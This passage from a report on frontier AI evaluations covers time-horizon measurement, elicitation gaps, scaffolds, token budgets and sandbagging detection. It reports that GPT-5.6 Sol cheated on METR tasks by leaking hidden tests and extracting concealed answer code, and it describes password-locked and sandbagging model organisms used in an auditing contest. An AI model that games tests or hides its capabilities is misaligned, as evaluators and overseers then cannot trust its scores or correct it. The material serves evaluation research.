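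Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, so a model may have seen their answers in training. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had already scored 100% on one of them. On the other four, it succeeded in 0–50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Barry suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, in which case the drop would show how much a few tasks can change the horizon estimate.

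The corrections can also add up. On private tasks alone, with the noise removed, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. If a policy had a cutoff at eight hours, the published figure and the estimate from the common-slope curve would both be above it. Correcting for noise alone, or dropping the public tasks alone, would put the model below it.

### Overstatement and the elicitation gap

Most of Barry's corrections lower the horizon, so the published figures for recent models may overstate what those models did under METR's test conditions. An elicitation gap has the opposite effect. If Opus 4.6's true horizon in METR's set-up were 7 hours 38 minutes, and Anthropic's researchers could raise it by 57% with better tools, the published 11 hours 59 minutes would be correct for those researchers, but only because the two errors cancelled.

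Overstating the horizon makes a rule-out claim safer, since the model has to stay below the cutoff on an inflated figure. But evaluators can't rely on this as a safety margin, because the size of the overstatement is so uncertain and other errors understate the horizon. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length. If several professionals fail a task, it is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis whose code is almost all AI-written, found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long compared with those of experts who already know the project, because the people it hired lacked that background.

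The reanalysis also shows that systematic errors in human times matter more than random ones. When ErnestScribbler treated the uncertainty in these times as independent from task to task, the intervals widened by 14%. When the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error shared by all models shifts every point on the trend line equally and doesn't change its slope. Such an error can still change a threshold verdict, which depends on the horizon of a single model.

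Barry ranks the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty and finds that reasonable changes to the analysis generally give results within the published intervals. This is good evidence that sampling error is larger than most of METR's modelling errors. It does not show whether sampling error is larger than the elicitation gap, because Barry reanalysed existing results without varying the elicitation. However, METR found only small differences when it ran the same models with two different sets of evaluation software.

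### When a model cheats

In June 2026, one scoring decision mattered more than all of these errors. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

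METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The interval under the standard scoring rule ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than six times the upper limit. The interval doesn't include these estimates because the bootstrap resamples attempts that reviewers have already scored, so every round uses the same scoring rule. With more attempts and tasks, METR could have narrowed the interval around 11.3 hours without learning whether the rule was right.

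Counting cheating as success assumes that finding the answer shows the same ability as working it out. This is implausible for automated research, because a researcher with a new problem has no hidden answer to find. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly. Where it could have, the score is too low because of an elicitation gap. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so better instructions might recover some of those successes. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated would be reasonable if it had cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, reflects this missing data.

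METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. The argument is reasonable if those models were well short of full automation. However, a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it, and the conclusion also relies partly on the developer's own scores. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says it did not change any conclusion because of OpenAI's review.

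METR had relied more on the time horizon seven months earlier. When it judged in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the upper end was under six hours, in the range where the suite still had plenty of tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

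### Measurements since GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's September 2026 pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks instead of the full suite. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten business days. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not design it to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Five tasks can support only a weak statistical claim about what a model cannot do.

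In November, METR published a study of the same question based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that an index of benchmark scores showed capabilities improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a range about a third wider than the interval on a ratio scale. According to METR, the index may exaggerate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, but wider automation of research could also make it an underestimate.

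METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the study showed that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check her reading in detail because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

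METR has also assessed public models with a new set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The longer tasks should reduce the sampling error at the top of the range. The open-ended ones address a proxy error, since a model may do well on tasks that a program can score and much worse on work that requires judgement.

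Data from inside OpenAI suggest that this proxy error is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. On METR's suite, the curve for Opus 4.6, which was released eight months earlier, gives success rates of about 66–75% and 56–66% for the same lengths. The comparison is only approximate, because OpenAI used different models and estimated both the task lengths and whether the agents had succeeded. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

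## Scaffolding, token budgets and later updates

Barry's reanalysis of the time-horizon data left the elicitation unchanged. To measure the effect of elicitation, evaluators have to test the same model twice, with a better scaffold, more tools or a larger token budget the second time. If the relevant actor could do what the evaluators did in the second test, the difference between the two scores is a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap in the first, because the actor may be able to do even better.

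### What each choice does to the score

The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* raise p(e) in different ways. They include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, scaffolds that guide the model's decisions, and choosing the best of several candidate responses.

A missing tool limits the score a model can reach. If a task requires running code and the scaffold cannot run any, the success rate will be close to zero however many attempts the evaluators make.

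The action format matters because the scaffold has to extract a command from the model's text. Suppose a model writes an unreadable command 2% of the time and each error ends the attempt. It would get through a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), even if it made no other mistakes. A format that suits the model removes this loss without making it more capable.

Planning loops have the model write out its next steps before it acts, or delegate parts of the work to copies of itself. They help a model that loses track of long tasks, but they use tokens and can keep the model following a bad plan.

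A scaffold that chooses among several candidate actions can greatly raise the success rate because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model picks a sound action 90% of the time, and one bad action ruins the attempt. The success rate is then 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If choosing among candidates raises the rate of sound actions to 95%, the success rate rises to 36%. Real gains are usually smaller, since models recover from many bad actions and the program that picks the action also makes mistakes.

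A token budget limits how long the model can keep trying:

p(B) = share of attempts that reach a solution within B tokens

As the budget B grows, p(B) rises until the only attempts still failing are ones that would fail on any budget. Evaluators can also divide the tokens among several attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success. This helps an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, which is usually easy with a break-in.

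### METR's tests of GPT-4 and o1-preview

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 compared the effects of the developer's work and the evaluators' own. Its 195 tasks, in 12 families, included repairing servers, cloning a simple web game and answering hard science questions. METR first tested the raw model and two versions that had been through OpenAI's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. All three used a basic scaffold with tools for running Bash commands and Python code.

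METR then kept the June 2023 version of the model and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to the chat format that OpenAI's models use for calling tools, and added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model generated eight possible actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate, with 95% interval |
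|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools, best of eight actions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about 25 points, far more than sampling error could explain. An evaluator who had tested only the raw model would have reported an upper limit of 7% for a model that could reach 30% with the same scaffold after post-training. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before testing it. Gaps this large are mainly a risk in tests of early versions of a model, because released versions have usually been through post-training.

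METR's own scaffold work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, but there may still have been a real gain. If the two intervals were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about zero to 16 points, and a 16-point gain would have raised the score by half. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks.

METR gave reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It dropped some task families on which an agent built on the newer GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the weighting, and better tools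 may help less with those than with long computer tasks.

In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's scaffolds improved it much less. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. These results support only a weaker claim than the one in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI evaluations, which describes METR's work as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than the model version.

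Later in 2024, METR reviewed about 150 failed attempts from its tests of GPT-4o on 77 tasks, and roughly half looked as if modest extra work might fix them. When METR corrected one type of mistake in ten failed attempts, four then succeeded. The exact 95% confidence interval for this success rate is 12% to 74%, so sampling error also limits what evaluators can learn about an elicitation gap.

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received the model on 3 September and finished on the 9th. With a simple scaffold, o1-preview scored below the public models on METR's tasks. It was good at planning and writing code in one attempt, but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR therefore adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among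 several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with METR's standard scaffold.

Much of the gain came from fitting the scaffold to an unfamiliar kind of model, since the same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. The adapted agent's score also depended partly on the models that o1-preview advised. Even so, METR had found a large improvement in less than a week and thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits. METR reported that o1-preview had not exceeded the best public model, but that METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities.

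### Commercial coding agents against simple scaffolds

By 2026, AI companies had put a lot of work into their own programming scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If models performed much better with these than with METR's simpler scaffolds, published time horizons would be too low. METR compared the two kinds of scaffold in February 2026.

METR's ReAct scaffold has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Its Triframe scaffold, which METR originally built for o1-preview, uses one copy of the model to give strategic advice, others to propose actions and others to rate those actions. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can send out helpers to search code or plan. Both commercial products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

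With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, almost exactly what we would expect from two equally good scaffolds. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant. Smaller checks on three other models in 2025 had also found no major improvement.

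Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that limit. METR reran the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time-horizon estimate barely changed.

This is the best evidence that the elicitation gap can be small. METR compared its scaffolds with widely used ones on the tasks it uses for its published figures, and it checked the transcripts for technical faults. It rescored some correct answers that had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

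The comparison can't rule out a modest gain, because the confidence intervals on time horizons are wide. METR's analyst thought that small changes to the commercial scaffolds, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might produce moderately better results. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for OpenAI's Codex, might also do better in that scaffold, although the analyst doubted that it would more than double the horizon. But a doubling would be enough to change the verdict on a model just below a cutoff.

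Both commercial products are also designed for a person to check in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user, though none was present. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A human attacker could have told it to start again, so p* for such an attacker could be higher than either scaffold's score.

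### Larger budgets in cyber tests

Evaluators cap tokens because long attempts cost money, and for years the cap rarely mattered. In METR's GPT-4 study, results levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. METR later used a cap of 2 million. In a 2025 discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a staff member wrote that this cap was meant to be too high to hold models back, but might have become outdated.

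AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) found that typical budgets had become too low for cyber tests. AISI worked with Irregular, a security company that also tests AI models, to run models from November 2025 or earlier with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its scaffold compressed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates kept rising at budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

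AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It gave a hypothetical example to warn that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. That increase would require more than five points per doubling. AISI also cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

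AISI's *More compute, more capability* later reported measurements in which the best models' 80% time horizon on short cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. METR's sampling error on a time horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction. If AISI's is similar, the sevenfold increase for the best models is well outside it. The comparison is loose because the two organisations use different tasks and AISI's horizon is for an 80% success rate.

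A fixed token budget lowers a time horizon in particular because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time or somewhat more slowly. If tokens had been the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would therefore have raised the horizon at least 20-fold. It rose sevenfold, so the models must also have failed for other reasons.

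AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", shows how badly a confidence interval can mislead when the token budget is too small. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who used a billion tokens to test Mythos Preview in 100 attempts of 10 million each would probably have seen no completions, and could have excluded success rates above 3% with 95% confidence. AISI instead made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and saw three completions with the first version of Mythos Preview and six with the second. The 100 shorter attempts would have given a much narrower interval, but the estimate of what an attacker could do would have been far less accurate.

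These results seem to conflict with METR's finding that quadrupling Opus 4.5's tokens made almost no difference. METR's smaller increase in tokens can't fully explain the discrepancy, because if the time horizon had grown as steeply with the budget on METR's tasks as it did on AISI's, four times the tokens would have multiplied it by about 2.5. But METR started from 8 million tokens, and extra tokens may already have been helping less by that point. The kind of task probably matters too. In cyber tests, a model can often check whether an exploit works and try again, and AISI suspects that extra tokens help less where such feedback is missing or unreliable.

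### Whether the curves level off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, tested this across several fields. For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above the largest normally used and averaged the gains across models. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Change in tokens per attempt | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
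|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above their usual levels would improve scores little on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, however, the budget rose by only about 37%, and scores were climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The slope is uncertain because the budget increase was so small, but it doesn't suggest that models were close to their limit.

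In the cyber tests, McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if its slope at the end was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the curves for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", the curves for three of five models were still rising at 100 million. Most of the cyber curves therefore had not levelled off within the budgets AISI tested. However, one point per tenfold increase is a small gain, so a model that only just meets this criterion would improve little with any budget an attacker could afford.

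A flat curve can also have different causes. The two models that levelled off on "The Last Ones" were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. In April, AISI had reported that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that curves also stay flat when the tasks are too easy, or so hard that models almost never solve them. A flat curve shows that more tokens would not help with that scaffold on those tasks, but a better scaffold could make the curve rise again.

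How the evaluators count success affects the curves too. In the cyber tests, models learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying until they did or ran out of tokens. This is fair for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. The same setup would be too generous for a task such as designing a laboratory procedure, where finding out whether it works takes weeks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure depends on counting a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

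### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 8 points on one test is hard to compare with a sevenfold rise in time horizon on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the extra compute a developer would need in initial training to get the same improvement. They used it to measure post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after initial training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and fine-tuning on better data.

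Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without the enhancement and p′ with it. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to score p′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there was about 1. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of about 9 on two sets of mathematics problems and less on others.

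Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the initial training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Some techniques made each use of the model up to 200 times more expensive, but this matters little to someone who needs only a few successes.

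These figures don't measure the elicitation gap in a modern test. Davidson and colleagues took their results from papers that introduced new techniques and ran no experiments themselves, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. For some scaffolds they couldn't calculate a gain, because a model without the scaffold could not attempt the task. Many of the enhancements have since become standard. An evaluator who gives a reasoning model a command line has already captured much of what step-by-step prompts and tools added to the models of 2021 to 2023. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step reasoning on more recent models, they found smaller gains.

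METR's GPT-4 study allows a very rough check. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's post-training raised scores about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of compute, METR's scaffold work was equivalent to only about a twofold increase. The range of 5 to over 20 therefore fits a first round of enhancement better than further work on an already well-tuned model.

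AISI has cited an existing measurement, a range of five to twenty times, as evidence that elicitation matters. Its token experiments provide a more recent measurement in a different unit. At a budget of 2.5 million tokens, time horizons on AISI's short cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from the larger budget equals about 13 months of progress.

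Multiplying such gains together is unreliable unless the combination has been tested. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much enhancements add up to when combined. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, reasoning, scaffolding, tools and other choices each preserve a fraction of a model's performance, and the product is about 12% of what the best set-up would achieve. They acknowledge that the choices are not independent and can make up for one another. Several of their fractions come from comparisons in which the model changed along with the set-up. For instance, their figure for removing the scaffold also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

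### Gains that arrive after the verdict

Even perfect elicitation on the day of the test can leave a gap later in the period that the verdict covers.

Developers often keep training a model after evaluators test it. For the *o1 system card*, OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview on hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. It solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. The higher scores did not change OpenAI's verdict that the cyber risk was low. OpenAI had also tested a version without the additional safety training. That version performed about as well as the final model, so its results would have been a better guide.

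The change in Mythos Preview was more serious. A newer version completed "Cooling Tower" a month after AISI had reported that the April version could not, so a claim ruling out such attacks would have been out of date within weeks. AISI noted that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. But it also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

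A developer that keeps its model on its own servers controls when it releases a new version and can test it first. It has much less control over scaffolds, which anyone with access to the model can build. Davidson and colleagues expected enhancements to keep improving because researchers were already combining them and building on earlier versions. One agent design, LATS, outperformed several predecessors within months. The record in the two years since METR's GPT-4 study is more mixed. METR found a large gain when o1-preview was new and unusual, but Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage even after years of commercial work on coding agents. This suggests that later scaffolds are most likely to overturn a verdict when the model is a new kind and the evaluators had only a few days with it.

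Attackers can already afford many large token budgets, and falling prices let them afford larger ones. In AISI's tests with up to 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If the most expensive attempt used its whole budget, a billion tokens would cost no more than about $1,200 at the same price per token. An attacker may need only one success, but an evaluator who made five billion-token attempts at each of 71 tasks would spend up to about $430,000. Evaluators can therefore run out of money for large budgets long before a serious attacker does.

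Irregular has proposed choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, calculated by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. That shows what an attack would cost an efficient attacker. The method is less suitable for a rule-out claim, because a state or a well-funded criminal group may be willing to pay far more than the minimum.

METR's evaluation protocol includes a safety margin for enhancements that the developer might add before the next test, or that outsiders might add, particularly if they steal the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level that currently looks dangerous. AISI thinks current elicitation experiments may help forecast what later models will do with less effort.

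The size of the margin is still largely guesswork. In a draft for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast compute-equivalent gains grow after a model's release. They called their results very rough and the existing data insufficient. They wanted experiments on how enhancements combine, and direct measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's budget experiments now provide such measurements for cyber, and they suggest that a margin based on past models may be too small. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so tests with a small budget have understated capability by more with each generation.

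## Refusals, sandbagging and what fine-tuning recovers

Better tools and larger token budgets only help a model that is trying to do the task. A capable model can still score low because it refuses, nobody has trained it to work the way the test requires, or it deliberately underperforms (sandbags). Evaluators can try to overcome all three problems by fine-tuning the model before testing it, and several experiments have measured how much performance this recovers.

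### Why more attempts don't reveal the problem

Suppose a model succeeds at a rate q when it tries and at a lower rate w when it holds back, and that it holds back in a share r of its attempts. Its true success rate on the test is then

p(e) = (1 − r) × q + r × w

If the relevant actor can get the model to try every time, p* equals q and the elicitation gap is r × (q − w). Like any elicitation gap, it stays the same however many attempts the evaluators make.

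Holding back can also make a score look more precise. A model that would succeed 60% of the time if it tried, but refuses nine times in ten, scores 6% because refusals count as failures. Over 100 attempts, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 without refusals. If the model always refuses, the score doesn't vary at all, and 1,000 refusals would appear to rule out success rates above 0.3%.

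This happened with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the released version scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

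Evaluators can find refusals by reading the transcripts and count them separately from failed attempts. Transcripts also often show problems with the task format, such as commands that the scaffold cannot read. These problems can have a large effect on scores. In METR's tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. Sandbagging is harder to see because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. A model that imitated a weaker model would get the weaker model's scores, with the same random variation, and a model that held back only on certain tasks would look like one that found those tasks hard.

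### Skills locked behind a password

To find out whether an elicitation technique works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when they supplied it.

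The main experiments had models with about 7 billion parameters write code, solve maths problems, explain mistakes in code and answer multiple-choice questions. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of the size.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one contains much less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password.

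The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often scored well below what it achieved with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for biological and cyber risks, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, even training on the reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

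If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations when the locked model was imitating a weaker model that was reasonably good at the task. It did much worse on maths, because Pythia-1B is very bad at maths and a model imitating it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. At a success rate of 0.1%, for instance, 640 attempts would yield fewer than one correct answer on average.

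Fine-tuning might remove the lock easily only because fine-tuning put it there. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task. Models that had the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples. The researchers also warn that in real models a hidden skill might be less prominent, or might depend on something more complicated in the context than the presence of a password.

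### An attempt to catch the sandbaggers

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models in their experiments were hiding capabilities, but evaluators of a new model don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic set up to recreate that situation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers.

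The red team trained one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on hacking challenges. The three harmless models were there to attract false accusations. One used too many double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed Cedar and accused all three harmless models, including a copy of the team's small trusted comparison model padded with layers that did nothing. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it lowered its suspicion of Oak and ended with two correct out of five.

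The table combines the blue team's results with tests that the researchers ran after the contest.

| Technique | Cedar (sandbags widely) | Oak (sandbags on hacking only) | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Smaller gains than some harmless models | 8 points on hacking | Often as large as the sandbaggers' gains |
| One correct demonstration of the same task | Rose above its password score | About 35 points on hacking | Up to 10 points on some tasks, more on tic-tac-toe |
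| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains, including 17 points on hacking | No gain on hacking | 10 points in one case |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

A single demonstration of the right task fully recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Evaluators who only want an accurate score can ignore this, because they need the model's best performance whatever caused the earlier shortfall. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the evaluation tasks before measuring them, instead of relying on detecting sandbagging.

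Fine-tuning can fail to recover an ability if the training tasks differ from the test. Training Oak on demonstrations of general reasoning and ordinary coding left its hacking score unchanged. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that recovery spread between subjects, but in that experiment the model was hiding its ability in all of them. Training on a subject that the lock had not covered was much less effective.

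Training a model not to refuse is the usual way to make a helpful-only model, but here it recovered no hidden performance. Refusals fell almost to zero while most test scores got worse. In earlier work, including Hofstätter and colleagues' 2025 paper *The Elicitation Game*, such training did recover hidden performance from password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often used anti-refusal examples much closer to the test tasks. They also say that a model trained only to stop openly refusing might learn to do badly instead. A low refusal rate in a helpful-only model is therefore weak evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

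Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected deception in Cedar. But they also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Prompting was also subject to sampling error, because there were too many combinations of model, task and prompt for the team to run each one often enough to tell a real improvement from chance.

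These results come from one blue team and two sandbagging models, both based on Llama-3.3-70B, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models had no need to reason about whether to do it. A model that planned its underperformance might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the evaluators' methods and resist them. Later researchers still treat fine-tuning as the baseline to beat. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that it already works where researchers have the weights.

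### Whether deployed models do this

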